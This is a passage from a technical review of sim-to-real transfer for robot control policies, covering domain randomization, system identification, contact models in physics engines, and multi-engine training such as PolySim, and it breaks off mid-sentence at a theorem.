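By 2025, domain randomization was standard. In their review, Aljalbout and colleagues say it contributed to four-legged walking, object handling with a robot hand, and a drone that raced at the level of human champions. For manipulation, teams often combine simulated data with real recordings. Aljalbout and colleagues cite work in which training camera-guided robots on both had advantages over training on simulated data alone.

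Humanoid projects follow a similar routine. *AdaptManip* (2026) trains a humanoid to lift and carry boxes. It randomizes the robot's mass, the ground friction, the motor controllers' gains, and the box's size, mass and center of mass. The policy must pass a sim-to-sim test in MuJoCo before it is transferred without further tuning to a Unitree G1.

Some randomization ranges in use are narrow. *Humanoid SRL* (2026), which adds extra limbs to a humanoid, varies motor strength by only 5% in either direction and delays commands by 0 to 20 milliseconds. By comparison, Peng and colleagues varied joint damping by a factor of 100 in 2017. Narrow ranges make sense only if the simulator already matches the robot closely, so successful transfer today may depend more on the simulator's accuracy and less on randomization than it did in 2017.

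Most of this work shows that a complete system transfers to real robots, but not how much of the success is due to randomization. *VLK* (2026) compares policies trained with and without visual randomization for a camera-guided humanoid. Without it, the robot succeeded at a walking task 41% of the time. Varying the camera during training raised this to 48%, varying the lighting to 87%, and varying both to 90%. But the test was run in simulation, with the kinds of random lighting and camera changes that the best policy had trained with. The results are therefore good evidence that the policy learned to cope with those changes, but only indirect evidence about performance on the real robot.

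The 2026 test of humanoids on soft ground does not fill this gap, because both methods it compared varied the simulation in some way.

### A bicycle that breaks its wheels

*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed recent record of failures. The robot is a riderless bicycle that balances, steers and jumps by moving its upper body.

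A policy trained with all randomization and noise switched off survived in simulation about as often as the others and was only slightly slower. On the real robot, it caused strong vibrations and the bicycle fell immediately. The number of attempts is not reported, but the contrast resembles Muratore and colleagues' finding that a policy can look fine in simulation and be useless outside it.

A randomized policy then rode an indoor course through a slalom, up a ramp, over a 1.2-metre gap and onto a staircase. It succeeded in 99% of simulated runs and in 8 of 10 real ones. In both failed real runs, the robot fell just after landing.

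The results were weaker outdoors. The bicycle made 79 runs on a mountain-bike trail over four days, and only two ended with the robot balancing at a standstill. The longest run covered 242 metres of the trail, which is almost a kilometre long. On one day, new leaves had changed the look of the trail, and the robot's vision system marked more of the path as impassable. Half of that day's runs on the lower part of the trail ended within 25 metres. These were failures of perception, which more variation in simulated friction or mass would have done little to prevent.

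The team slightly widened the randomization ranges before the last day. The distance the bicycle covered before falling that day was not significantly different from its distance on the two other good days, but with around 20 runs a day, the team could have missed a modest improvement.

During development, the indoor policy sometimes rode too slowly over the ramp, and the rear wheel struck the front edge of the stairs before landing. This worked in simulation, but in reality it burst tyres and broke rims and even carbon frames. Over several months, the team eliminated this and two other failures by adjusting the randomization and the course, aiming for a policy that rode cautiously enough to avoid them but boldly enough to finish.

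### What else helps a policy transfer

Randomization is rarely the only precaution. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) randomizes its simulator and also penalizes abrupt changes in the commands, high joint accelerations and large torques. Aljalbout and colleagues say such penalties have become common. They also cite experiments on drones and humanoids in which building smoothness into the training algorithm worked better than adding a penalty to the reward.

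Other measures make the simulator more accurate or the robot easier to simulate. Teams measure the real robot's masses, delays and friction, or train a network on recordings to correct the simulator's mistakes. They may also improve the fast controller that turns a policy's commands into motor currents, or start with slow movements, where errors matter less. Andrychowicz and colleagues left the hand's touch sensors out of the policy's observations because they would have been hard to simulate. They also locked one wrist joint, and the median score on the block task rose from 13 to 28.5, though they measured the two scores at different times.

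Any of these could be responsible for part of a successful transfer. Randomized dynamics are not always necessary, since Xie and colleagues got a real four-legged robot to walk without them in 2020.

Penalties on violent movement can remove an exploit directly. For example, a penalty on sudden changes in the commands would have lowered the scores of Karl Sims's virtual swimmers for the twitching that gave them free energy. If a team uses both a penalty and randomization and sees no exploits, either could be the reason.

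### Failures that never reach publication

Transfer is probably less reliable than it looks in published papers. Successes are easier to publish than failures, and teams seldom report how many policies they tried on the hardware before the one they present. The bicycle's 8 successes out of 10 came on the final day of indoor testing, after months of adjustments. OpenAI's 2018 result also followed months of tuning.

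Because of this tuning, a "zero-shot" policy may still depend on information from the real robot. Strictly, the term means only that the policy had no training on that robot. The engineers may have tried earlier versions on it, seen what went wrong, and changed the simulator or the ranges. Information from the robot then gets into the policy through their changes. The general recipe for transfer that Aljalbout and colleagues give ends with adjusting the simulation based on real performance and training again.

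When teams test repeatedly on real robots, they also remove some exploits themselves. If a policy breaks a wheel on the stairs, the team notices and makes a change, and the published policy no longer does it. A reader who sees only the final success rate could easily credit randomization instead. A team that could test only once on the real system would not be able to make such corrections.

### Does successful transfer show that exploits stopped paying?

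A higher success rate on the real robot can mean that the training ranges covered the robot's true parameter values, or that exploiting simulator errors no longer increased reward during training. It can also mean that noise and random pushes taught the policy to leave a margin for error.

Some of the evidence points to coverage or margin. If Muratore and colleagues are right about friction, the problem was coverage. Their policy failed because it was tuned to the wrong friction, and it need not have exploited anything. The large effects of timing and sensor noise in the puck experiment look more like a problem of margin. A policy that has always received perfect readings at exact intervals can react very sharply, and such reactions may overshoot on a real arm. The success with the packet of crisps also suggests a policy with some margin, since that change went beyond anything in training.

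The vision network from the Rubik's Cube project is an even better example of a failure that did not come from exploiting simulator errors. It learned to estimate the cube's position and orientation from labelled images, so, like the object detector of Tobin and colleagues, it had no reward to gain from those errors.

| Training images | Orientation error, simulated images | Orientation error, real images |
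|---|---|---|
| Randomized | 6.5° | 7.8° |
| Not randomized | 4.0° | 128.8° |

Without randomization, the network was more accurate in simulation but very inaccurate in reality. The robot experiments showed the same pattern. A large drop in performance on real hardware therefore does not prove that a policy had been exploiting its simulator.

Finding exploitation requires someone to look at what the policy did, as Jakobi and colleagues did in 1995 with the small wheeled robot whose controller relied on turning exactly ninety degrees. The bicycle that kept hitting the stairs is a modern case. Hitting them earned reward only because no impact can damage a simulated wheel, so this is simulator exploitation even without any intent to hit the stairs.

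It is less clear why the policy stopped exploiting the error. Changing friction or mass does not make a simulated rim break, so the error remained in every simulator. Perhaps the variation made it risky to cross the gap so slowly, because the bicycle would fall short under some of the sampled values, and the policy learned to ride faster. But the team also changed the course, and their account does not separate the effects of the two changes.

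A policy can also transfer successfully while still exploiting a simulator error slightly. On a flat indoor track, the bicycle completed 130 laps in a row without a fall, but an average lap took 6.85 seconds, compared with 6.1 in simulation. Jenelten and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the simulated motors and rolling resistance. The lap times alone don't show whether the policy was merely slower with weaker motors or had learned a riding style that helps only with unrealistically good ones.

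Aljalbout and colleagues point out that engineers cannot tell from a success rate where or why a transfer went wrong. *Physical AI* divides the possible causes into wrong dynamics, wrong sensor readings, situations missing from training, and a definition of success that does not match real success. It argues that engineers should identify the cause before changing anything, because each needs a different remedy. The bicycle had at least two of these problems, with the stairs and with the leaves.

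A team could run a better test of coverage by measuring a robot carefully, then training one policy on a narrow range around the measured values and another on a wide range that excludes them. If the narrow range works as well as ordinary randomization, coverage is probably enough to explain the transfer. If the range that excludes the true values also works, coverage cannot fully explain it. PolySim's humanoid is relevant to the separate question of whether varying the physics engine itself helps.

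To test whether randomization reduces exploitation, the team could put a known flaw into the simulator, such as a contact error that gives a walking robot a free push. They would then train policies with different amounts of randomization and count how often each one uses the flaw. Some versions of the experiment should have the flaw in every simulator and others in only a few. The team would need a real robot only at the end, to check whether the policies that used the flaw least also transfer best.

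## How much should be randomized, and when is it better to measure the robot?

If the aim is to prepare a policy for the real robot, the randomization ranges should be about as wide as the engineer's uncertainty about that robot. Careful measurement reduces this uncertainty, which allows narrower ranges and often a faster or more precise policy. Measurement does much less to prevent exploits, because a simulator with perfectly measured masses and friction can still contain a bug that a policy can exploit for reward.

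### Too narrow and too wide

A narrow range may leave out the real robot. A very wide one asks a single policy to cope with physics that call for opposite behaviour, as very light and very heavy pucks do. Without memory, the policy has to compromise, often by moving cautiously, and even an adaptive policy needs time to find out which puck it has. (Worst-case objectives can cause similar caution.)

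Even modest randomization can lower a policy's reward during training. *GzDRL* (2026) trained policies to balance a pendulum on a simulated drone, with or without random changes of up to 10% in mass, inertia and motor response. The policy trained with these changes received less reward during training, 398 against 428, but more in a test with varied dynamics, 643 against 440.

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, the humanoid study that compared torque disturbances with parameter randomization, also tested three widths of randomization range. The typical error in forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.20 with medium ones and 0.27 with wide ones. The team had tuned the medium ranges for this robot, so their better result is unsurprising.

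Very wide randomization ranges can include impossible tasks. Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, trained a robot arm to swing a peg on a soft rope into a hole. When they varied the sizes widely, many simulators had a peg too big for the hole or a rope too short to reach it. In a second task, opening a drawer, they varied only the cabinet's sideways position. The policy learned to open the drawer when the standard deviation was 2 centimetres, but at 10 centimetres it only got as far as reaching the handle.

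The drawer result seems to have been a failure of learning. Incompatible physics can't explain it, because the policy received the handle's position and could have adjusted its reach. Longer training might have fixed the problem. OpenAI's robot hand needed about thirty times as much training when everything was randomized.

Sometimes widening the randomization range merely stops helping. *AffordSim* (2026) tested policies that learned from simulated demonstrations to put a real banana on a plate. As the range of object positions in training grew from zero to 10, 15, 20 and 30 centimetres, the best policy's success rate went from 10% to 30%, 40%, 50% and 40%. The final drop is only one more failure in ten trials, and the wider ranges also came with more demonstrations, so the data show a plateau at most.

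The combinations of values matter as well as the width of each range. Friction is normally higher before an object starts to slide (static friction) than while it is sliding. The standard routine in the simulator Isaac Lab draws the static and sliding values independently and, if the sliding value is larger, lowers it to match the static one, so the two are equal in many draws. For their bicycle, Jenelten and colleagues drew the sliding value first and then a static value at least as large.

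### Which properties to vary

Some robots need little or no randomization. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) trained policies for the Laikago, a four-legged robot, in a simulator with fixed dynamics. The real robot walked, trotted and paced without further training, although an earlier team had needed extra adaptation on the same model of robot. It stayed upright with 8 to 10 kilograms of bricks on its back and with 16 milliseconds of added delay. It did worse on slopes than in simulation, climbing 4 degrees instead of 11 to 13. To avoid damage, the team used only one policy per gait in these tests.

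Xie and colleagues traced their success to two design choices. The policy received an estimate of the body's velocity, and the joint controllers acted like soft springs, which made the robot less sensitive to exactly when a foot touched the ground. When the team removed the velocity estimate or made the springs four times as stiff, the policies failed on the real robot, even when mass, inertia, joint stiffness and delay were randomized in training.

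Randomization also made them worse in several simulated tests. For the pacing gait without the velocity estimate, it cut the tolerable extra load from 18 to 9 kilograms and the tolerable sideways push from 22 to 13 newtons. It raised the tolerable delay from 12 to 38 milliseconds, but the real robot's delay was under 4 milliseconds, so the extra tolerance was unnecessary. With the better design, randomization lowered the trot's top speed from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second.

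Varying one relevant property was more useful. A policy trained with random delays of up to 20 milliseconds, and no other randomization, coped with delays of 32 milliseconds both in simulation and on the robot, compared with 17 for a policy trained without random delays. Xie and colleagues therefore advise engineers to find out in simulation which properties make a policy fail, and to randomize only those.

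Their results probably exaggerate the harm from randomization. The policies had no memory, and each trained for at most 1,000 iterations, which may have been too few for the harder, randomized task. The robot was also easy to simulate, and its manufacturer had measured its body mass to within about 5%. By contrast, the simulator for the puck task was barely calibrated, and the policy trained there without randomization always failed.

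Other teams have found that randomizing some properties helps more than randomizing others. Jenelten and colleagues saw no clear benefit on the real bicycle from randomizing the gains of its motor controllers. For camera-guided robot arms, *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that varying the camera's position and the table's height helped more than varying backgrounds, lighting or clutter.

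Exarchos, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Transfer via Kinematic Domain Randomization and Adaptation*, got good results by randomizing the lengths of a robot's leg segments, which engineers seldom do because they can measure those lengths almost exactly. They trained policies on a simulated Laikago, varying the lengths from 0.5 to 1.5 times their true values. For comparison, they trained other policies with varied dynamics, using ranges that had worked on a real robot. They then tested both sets of policies on the normal body with five kinds of simulated error, none of which either method had varied directly.

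| Test | Nothing varied | Dynamics varied | Leg lengths varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged simulator | 9,458 | 8,346 | 9,141 |
| One leg at half strength | 597 | 8,010 | 7,463 |
| Motors weaker at high speed | 4,980 | 5,635 | 5,112 |
| Joint angles offset | 79 | 220 | 5,401 |
| Elastic floor | 1,636 | 1,122 | 5,795 |
| Soft floor that feet sink into | 1,368 | 508 | 7,305 |
| Average of the five errors | 1,732 | 3,099 | 6,215 |

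Varying the dynamics worked slightly better against the two motor errors, while varying leg lengths worked much better against the other three. One of those three was a soft floor, which varying leg lengths can't reproduce, so the result is hard to explain by coverage. Exarchos and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that changing a leg length alters nearly every term in the equations of motion and so puts the robot in more varied situations, whereas friction, for instance, matters only during contact.

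The results come from one robot in one physics engine, with no hardware test. For each method and error, the table also gives the best of three policies, which an engineer could identify only by trying all three on the target.

Exarchos and colleagues then trained policies that receive the leg lengths as an input. On the target, they kept the body unchanged and gave the policy false lengths until they found values that made it walk well. With 30 trials per target, this raised the average to 7,248.

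The two 2020 studies give different advice because they address different problems. Xie and colleagues' advice suits a known weakness such as delay. Varying a property whose value the engineer already knows makes more sense against errors that nobody has identified, which would include most exploits.

### Measuring the robot

System identification replaces guesses about the robot with measurements. *AdaDexTrack* (2026) describes a typical procedure for an arm and hand. The engineers send each joint smooth back-and-forth commands and record how it moves. They replay the same commands in the simulator and adjust the joint's stiffness and damping until the simulated movement matches the recording. They still randomize the dynamics afterwards, with wider ranges for the objects the hand will hold.

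Traditional methods also need direct torque measurements, and *Achieving Precise and Reliable Locomotion with Differentiable Simulation-Based System Identification* (2025) points out that torque sensors are expensive, noisy and often missing. In its example, a simulated walking robot with default motor settings gradually fell over, while the real robot walked. With fitted settings, the simulated robot walked much like the real one.

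In *Traversing the Reality Gap via Simulator Tuning*, Collins, Brown and colleagues (2020) tuned five physics engines, three of them versions of Bullet, to match motion-capture recordings of a real arm doing ten simple tasks, eight of which involved moving an object. After tuning, the lowest error among the engines fell by between 14% and 91%, depending on the task, but never to zero. It fell least, by 14%, on a task in which the arm touched nothing. The Newton engine did best when the arm moved freely, and PyBullet did best on three of the four tasks with rolling objects.

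Their results also suggest that fitted parameters can hide structural errors. Tuning the parameters separately for each task and taking the best engine for each reduced the total error over the ten tasks by about 71%, but the best single setting found for all ten reduced it by only about 25%. If the equations were correct, the true masses and friction values should suit every task. The separate fits may therefore have compensated for wrong equations with wrong values, though the joint search was also harder and limited to a single engine, which could explain some of the gap.

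### Fitting the ranges to recordings

An engineer can also fit a whole distribution of simulators to the real robot, instead of a single best one. The method of Chebotar and colleagues, called SimOpt, alternates between training in simulation and short tests on the robot. For the peg on a rope, it worked as follows:

1. Start with a bell-shaped distribution over the simulator's parameters, such as the rope's stiffness and the joints' damping, centred on rough guesses.
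2. Train a policy on simulators drawn from this distribution, which took about seven minutes on 64 graphics processors.
3. Run the policy three times on the real robot, recording the joint angles and the position of the peg.
4. Draw 9,600 sets of parameters, run the same policy with each, and measure how far each simulated run strays from the recordings.
5. Shift the distribution towards the sets that came closest. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until there have been three such shifts, all based on the same recordings.
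6. Go back to step 2 with the new distribution.

In symbols, each shift looks for

minimize over φ: E_{ξ∼p_φ}[ D(τ_ξ, τ_real) ], subject to KL(p_φ ‖ p_old) ≤ ε,

where φ stands for the centre and spread of the distribution p_φ, and D is the difference between a simulated run τ_ξ and a real one τ_real. KL measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. The limit ε keeps the new simulators close to those the policy trained on, since its behaviour elsewhere would be a poor guide.

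The first policy missed the hole. The robot succeeded in 18 of 20 trials after two rounds, and in 20 of 20 on the drawer task after one. The fitted distribution also captured which values go together, such as a joint's compliance and damping. The team reports no comparison with well-chosen fixed ranges on the real robots, so the trials show that the method works but not how much it improves on such ranges.

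SimOpt is an online method because it needs the robot between rounds of training. Offline methods fit the distribution once, to existing recordings. *DROPO* (2022) presents an offline method that looks for the distribution under which the recorded movements are most probable. Fickinger and colleagues analysed the limits of this approach.

*Online vs. Offline Adaptive Domain Randomization Benchmark* (Tiboni, Arndt and colleagues, 2022) compared two online and two offline methods on four simulated walking and running robots, using a differently configured simulator in place of reality. Each method got at most five recordings, or about ten seconds of movement.

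DROPO did best overall, often with a single recording. But it repeatedly resets the simulator to the recorded state, so it requires a complete record of that state, and a soft rope's changing shape is hard to record. SimOpt solved most tasks within five recordings, but when one of its early policies behaved badly, the recordings were uninformative and later rounds did worse. BayRn, an online method that uses only the return on the target robot, did poorly when it had to fit eight or more parameters. With DROID, which is offline like DROPO, the fitted distribution shrank almost to a point, which turned the method into ordinary system identification.

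The benchmark tested "unmodeled phenomena" by setting some parameters 20% too low and not letting the methods correct them. These are still parameter errors, so the test gives little evidence of how the methods perform when the simulator's equations are wrong.

A policy can still be adjusted after the robot is in use. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) adapts a two-legged robot's policy using a learned model of the robot's dynamics, and reports success on oily ground and with a load of 80% of the robot's weight.

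### What theory says about width

The theoretical work of Chen and colleagues includes a simple argument for why excess width can hurt. Suppose some policy comes within C points of the best possible return in every simulator. The policy with the highest average return must do at least as well on average, so its average loss is also at most C. But this loss can be uneven. In the worst case, all of it falls on the simulators that resemble the real robot. If they make up a fraction p of the draws, the loss there can reach

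C / p,

plus a small amount for the remaining difference between those simulators and the robot. With C = 2, the limit is 20 points if a tenth of the simulators resemble the robot and 200 if only a hundredth do. Doubling the width of ten independent ranges divides p by about 1,000.

This is an upper limit, so the actual value may be lower. OpenAI's robot hand worked better with wider randomization ranges, though longer training may have contributed. The argument also assumes that one simulator in the family matches the real robot's dynamics exactly.

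In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied how the width of randomization should depend on the amount of data. They used a textbook problem in which the next state is a fixed linear function of the current state and action, plus noise, and the penalty grows with the squares of the state and action. An engineer runs N experiments, estimates the function's coefficients, and designs a controller in one of three ways: treating the estimates as exact, minimizing the average penalty over a region of plausible values around them, or guarding against the worst case in that region.

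Treating the fit as exact can fail badly when data are scarce. In one example, the state multiplies by 1.05 at each step unless the controller acts, but the fitted value is 1.01. The controller designed for 1.01 subtracts 0.0424 times the state. Under the fitted model, this would multiply the state by 0.968 at each step and shrink it, but the real state is multiplied by 1.008 and keeps growing. Within broad limits, a controller designed for the worst case in any region that contains 1.05 keeps the system stable.

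With plenty of data, treating the fitted model as exact works as well as any method can. Fujinami and colleagues proved that domain randomization then does equally well, up to a constant factor, if the randomized ranges narrow in proportion to one over the square root of the number of experiments. Four times as many experiments therefore justify ranges half as wide. The upper bound they proved on the worst-case method's performance loss is at least as high as the one for randomization, and often higher. In their simulations, randomization also needed fewer experiments than the exact-fit method to stabilize the system, but they could not prove this.

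These results mathematically support the usual practical advice, given for example in the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), to measure what matters first and randomize the uncertainty that remains. But they also assume that the true system belongs to the family of simulated systems. Fujinami and colleagues acknowledge that robustness to wrong models is a key explanation for the method's success in robotics, but leave its study for future work. If the simulator's equations are wrong, more data narrow the randomization ranges around the wrong simulator. An engineer who suspects structural errors should therefore keep the ranges much wider than the statistical analysis alone would require.

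### An argument against fitting one simulator closely

*Too Much of a Good Thing* (Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the humanoid company Apptronik and the University of Texas, argues that fitting a simulator closely to a robot has its own drawbacks. Measurements fitted to one simulator may not carry over to another, because engines implement friction and contact differently. A team that has spent months matching one engine to its robot can't easily try a second, a problem the paper calls "simulator lock-in".

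They also argue that an accurate simulator can be bad for learning. Early in training, a policy explores by sending random target angles to the joints. By their reasoning, if every dimension of a robot doubles, the joints need about 16 times the stiffness to hold it up, but the motors can deliver only about 8 times the torque. The same random command therefore uses twice the share of the available torque. A large humanoid's motors quickly reach their limits, and the policy learns little from its attempts.

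They propose learning the movement in an easy simulator and then adapting it in an accurate one. For Apptronik's Apollo robot, they trained a walking policy in Isaac Lab without delays, joint friction or torque limits, along with a network that predicts the robot's next pose. They then trained a second policy to follow those predicted poses in a carefully validated MuJoCo model, and ran that policy on the robot. They give no success rates and no comparison with ordinary training, so the Apollo example only illustrates their argument. Their claim that broad randomization has fallen out of use is too strong, since recent humanoid projects still randomize, though some use narrow ranges.

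### What measurement does to exploits

Measurement removes an exploit only if the exploit depends on a wrong number. For example, weighing the can precisely would not have stopped PhysX from throwing it out of the basket.

Narrowing the ranges can even raise an exploit's average reward. In the earlier example, a normal gait earns 10 everywhere, while an exploit earns 60 where a bug works and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the bug works only when friction is between 0.55 and 0.65. If training draws friction evenly from 0.2 to 1.0, the bug works in one draw out of eight, so the exploit averages 7.5, less than the gait's 10. If the engineer measures the friction as 0.6 and trains only between 0.55 and 0.65, the exploit earns 60 in every draw. The simulator is now more accurate, but the policy it produces may be useless on the robot. Whether real exploits are this sensitive to friction or mass is unknown,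 and most documented exploits look less sensitive.

Offline methods often use recordings of human demonstrations or older policies, which are unlikely to include the odd behaviour that a new policy will find. Online methods such as SimOpt run the new policy on the robot. If the policy relies on a simulator bug, the real run should look different from the simulated ones. SimOpt can only change parameters, so it may not be able to remove the bug, but a large difference that remains at every setting is a good reason to look for a structural error. BayRn favours simulators whose policies earn the highest return on the robot, so an exploit that fails on the robot counts against the simulator that produced it. Neither method has been tested with a planted bug, and both require the robot to try the exploit at least once, which would have broken another wheel in the bicycle example.

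## Does training across different physics engines add protection?

Training across engines probably protects against errors that only one engine makes, but the only direct evidence is one study of humanoids, tested almost entirely in simulation. Policies trained in three engines succeeded 56% of the time in a fourth, compared with 50% for policies trained in the best single engine. The idea is still a natural one, because a second engine brings different equations and code, which measuring the robot or widening the randomization ranges does not. A second engine is also an easy way to test a finished policy.

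### How engines differ

Engines differ most in how they calculate contact forces. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, compared the methods that robot simulators use. For rigid bodies, the forces should obey three rules:

- Touching surfaces can push each other apart but never pull, and surfaces that are separating exert no force.
- Friction is at most μ times the force that presses the surfaces together, where μ is the friction coefficient.
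- When surfaces slide, friction acts directly against the motion, at full strength.

Finding forces that obey all three rules is hard, so most engines relax at least one of them.

| Engines | What they relax | Effect on a sliding cube |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet, ODE, PhysX, DART | Friction has the same limit in every direction | Veers off a straight line |
| MuJoCo, Drake | Separating surfaces exert no force | Lifts off slightly and bounces |
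| RaiSim | Friction acts directly against the motion | Slides too fast |

The usual method in Bullet, ODE, PhysX and DART limits friction separately along two axes of the floor. If N is the force pressing the surfaces together, then

|friction along x| ≤ μN and |friction along y| ≤ μN.

Friction along either axis can reach μN, which is correct. Along a diagonal, both components can reach their limits at once, for a total of √2 × μN, which is 41% too much. Dividing μ by √2 corrects the diagonal but makes friction along the axes too weak. No value of μ is right in every direction, so randomizing μ does not remove the error.

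In MuJoCo and Drake, a sliding object can feel a contact force across a gap of about

time step × μ × sliding speed.

With steps of 2 milliseconds, a μ of 0.5 and a foot sliding at 1 metre per second, the gap is 1 millimetre. A shorter time step shrinks the gap but requires more computing. MuJoCo also makes contacts slightly soft to simplify the calculation, and Le Lidec and colleagues find no physical justification for the amount of softness. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) describes lift-off and creep as artifacts of relaxations like these. In creep, an object that friction should hold still slowly moves.

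Two engines can give similar results for ordinary walking but differ once the feet start to slide. Le Lidec and colleagues programmed the contact methods into one simulator and ran the same walking controller with each. On flat ground with good grip (μ = 0.9), the four-legged robot walked at nearly the same speed with every method, but on bumpy, slippery ground (μ = 0.3), its speed depended strongly on the method.

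Engines also differ in how they advance time. According to Beker and colleagues, most use a variant of Euler's method that updates each body's velocity and then moves the body at the new velocity. Unlike the plain Euler rule in Karl Sims's early simulator, this variant does not steadily add energy to a bouncing spring. MuJoCo and Drake have more elaborate methods that stay stable when forces change very quickly.

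Motor models can matter as much as contact. *Towards Effective Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer via Sim-to-Sim Transfer on Quadruped Robots* moved a walking policy for the four-legged ANYmal-C from Isaac Lab, which uses PhysX, to MuJoCo. The simulated joints behave like springs that pull towards the angle set by the policy. At the training stiffness of 40, the robot became unstable in MuJoCo, and it walked only after the stiffness was raised to 100. The gait then looked similar in both engines, but the contact forces were distributed quite differently between the legs. Over 25 seconds, the typical difference in the robot's position was more than 40 centimetres along each horizontal axis.

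### Testing a policy in a second engine

In a sim-to-sim test, engineers run a finished policy in an engine it was not trained in. For example, in *H2-COMPACT*, Bethala, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid in Isaac Gym to walk while helping a person carry a load. They varied the load and friction during training, checked the policy in MuJoCo, and then ran it on a real Unitree G1.

Running a policy in a second physics engine can expose exploits. If the policy's reward depends on a bug in PhysX, the reward should drop sharply in an engine without that bug. The test takes little computing and doesn't risk damaging a real robot. Isaac Lab's user guide *Sim-to-Sim Policy Transfer* calls it an essential step and says policies that pass are "much more likely to succeed on real robots". This is plausible, but the guide gives no data to support it.

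Policies can also fail for reasons unrelated to exploitation. MuJoCo lists ANYmal-C's joints leg by leg, while Isaac Sim lists all the joints of one hip type, then those of the other, then the knees. Without a conversion table, a command meant for a hip would reach a knee. The stiffness problem is another such false alarm. An engineer therefore has to watch how the policy fails. A robot that collapses at once probably has a conversion problem, while one that walks normally until it tries a particular trick is more likely to have been exploiting a simulator error.

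Results vary widely between pairs of engines. *UniLab* (2026) trained humanoid policies in two engines, MuJoCoUni and MotrixSim, and ran each policy 100 times in both. Policies for walking, dancing and flipping off a wall never ended an episode early in either engine. Switching engines lowered the success rate for a shuttle run from 100% to 92% in one direction and from 97% to 91% in the other. The wall flip still succeeded, but its average joint position error rose from about 4.4 to 6.1 centimetres.

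By contrast, humanoid policies that Lei and colleagues trained in Isaac Sim for their PolySim study succeeded only 3.6% of the time in MuJoCo. The two studies used different motions, engines and training settings, so it is unclear which difference explains the contrast. The low success rate shows that the policies depend heavily on something in their training engine, but not whether they exploit an error or are merely unprepared for different physics.

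A failed test also doesn't show which engine is wrong. The second engine may simulate contact less realistically than the first, as MuJoCo might with the setting that often threw the can out of the basket.

Testing a policy in MuJoCo becomes less informative with repeated use. If engineers keep changing the policy until it works there, they are in effect using MuJoCo for training. Morgenstein and colleagues do this openly by finishing their training in MuJoCo. This is reasonable because their MuJoCo model is carefully matched to the robot, but it means success in MuJoCo is no longer an independent check.

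### The PolySim experiments

PolySim trains one policy in several physics engines at once. Each engine runs as a separate program and sends its results to a central learner. A layer between the engines and the learner converts units and data formats, and matches friction, gravity, motor gains and robot models across the engines as closely as it can. The learner updates the policy using episodes from all the engines.

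Lei and colleagues trained a simulated Unitree G1 to imitate 14 recorded human motions of varying difficulty. They trained in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis, alone and in combination, and kept MuJoCo for testing. An attempt failed if the average position error across the body ever exceeded half a metre. They did not add parameter randomization in this comparison. Brackets in the table mark success rates in an engine the policies had trained in.

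| Trained in | Success in Isaac Gym | Success in Isaac Sim | Success in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Sim | 14.3% | (95.7%) | 3.6% |
| Genesis | 4.3% | 72.1% | 12.1% |
| Isaac Gym | (100%) | 32.1% | 50.0% |
| Isaac Sim and Genesis | 40.0% | (100%) | 10.0% |
| All three | (92.9%) | (100%) | 56.4% |

The headline result is that training on three engines raised the success rate in MuJoCo by 52.8 percentage points over training in Isaac Sim alone, the weakest single engine. The gain over Isaac Gym alone was 6.4 points. The percentages are consistent with ten attempts at each of the 14 motions, which would mean 79 successes against 70, a difference chance could easily produce. But the three-engine policies also followed the motions more closely in MuJoCo, with the lowest position and velocity errors.

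The choice of engines seems to matter more than the number. Training in both Isaac Sim and Genesis gave 10.0% success in MuJoCo, slightly less than Genesis alone. Most of the three-engine policies' success in MuJoCo may therefore come from including Isaac Gym. An engineer who knew which engine resembled the target could get most of the benefit by training in that engine alone, but with a real robot this is usually unknown.

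Results from the other test engines are better evidence for multi-engine training. There, policies trained in two engines did clearly better in an unfamiliar third engine than policies trained in either one alone. When tested in Isaac Gym, policies trained in both Isaac Sim and Genesis succeeded 40.0% of the time, compared with 14.3% and 4.3% for policies trained in only one of them. When tested in Isaac Sim, policies trained in both Isaac Gym and Genesis succeeded 82.9% of the time, compared with 32.1% and 72.1%.

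Adding engines takes little extra time if the slowest one is already in use. One round of training took 5.0 seconds with all three engines and 4.7 with Genesis alone. Isaac Gym alone took only 2.1 seconds, so an engineer could run more than twice as many rounds with it in the same time.

Lei and colleagues compared PolySim with parameter randomization on only one motion, called "Kobe".

| Training for the "Kobe" motion | Success in MuJoCo |
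|---|---|
| Isaac Gym, parameters randomized | 10% |
| Isaac Sim, parameters randomized | 10% |
| Isaac Sim and Isaac Gym | 10% |
| All three engines | 100% |

The jump from 10% to 100% came only with the third engine, and the two-engine policy did no better than parameter randomization. One motion is too few to show that varying the engine generally works better than varying the parameters.

Training in the engines one after another worked much less well than training in all of them at once. On five motions, when the policy was tested in an engine it had not trained in, sequential training raised success by 3.5 points in Isaac Sim and 4.9 in Genesis, but lowered it in Isaac Gym and MuJoCo. Adding a third engine to the sequence also reduced success in engines the policy had already trained in, by 10.7 points in Isaac Gym. The team's explanation is that learning in a new engine overwrites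 what the policy learned in earlier ones.

Finally, the team ran PolySim policies on a real G1 and reports that all of them worked without further training. But they don't say how many attempts they made, and they didn't test a policy trained in a single engine for comparison. They also added parameter randomization for these runs, which has often been enough for transfer on its own. The runs therefore show that policies trained in multiple engines can transfer to a real robot, but they don't show that multi-engine training improves transfer.

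None of these experiments measured exploitation. The policies imitated a reference motion, which leaves less room to gain reward by exploiting simulator errors than a reward for speed does. No later study appears to have trained one policy in several engines at once. The 2026 work described here uses a second engine for testing or for a later stage of training.

### What the PolySim theorem proves

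Lei and colleagues also offer a proof that a mixture of engines has a smaller reality gap than any single engine. They write an engine as a rule T(s′ | s, a), the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. The gap of an engine is its largest error about any policy's return:

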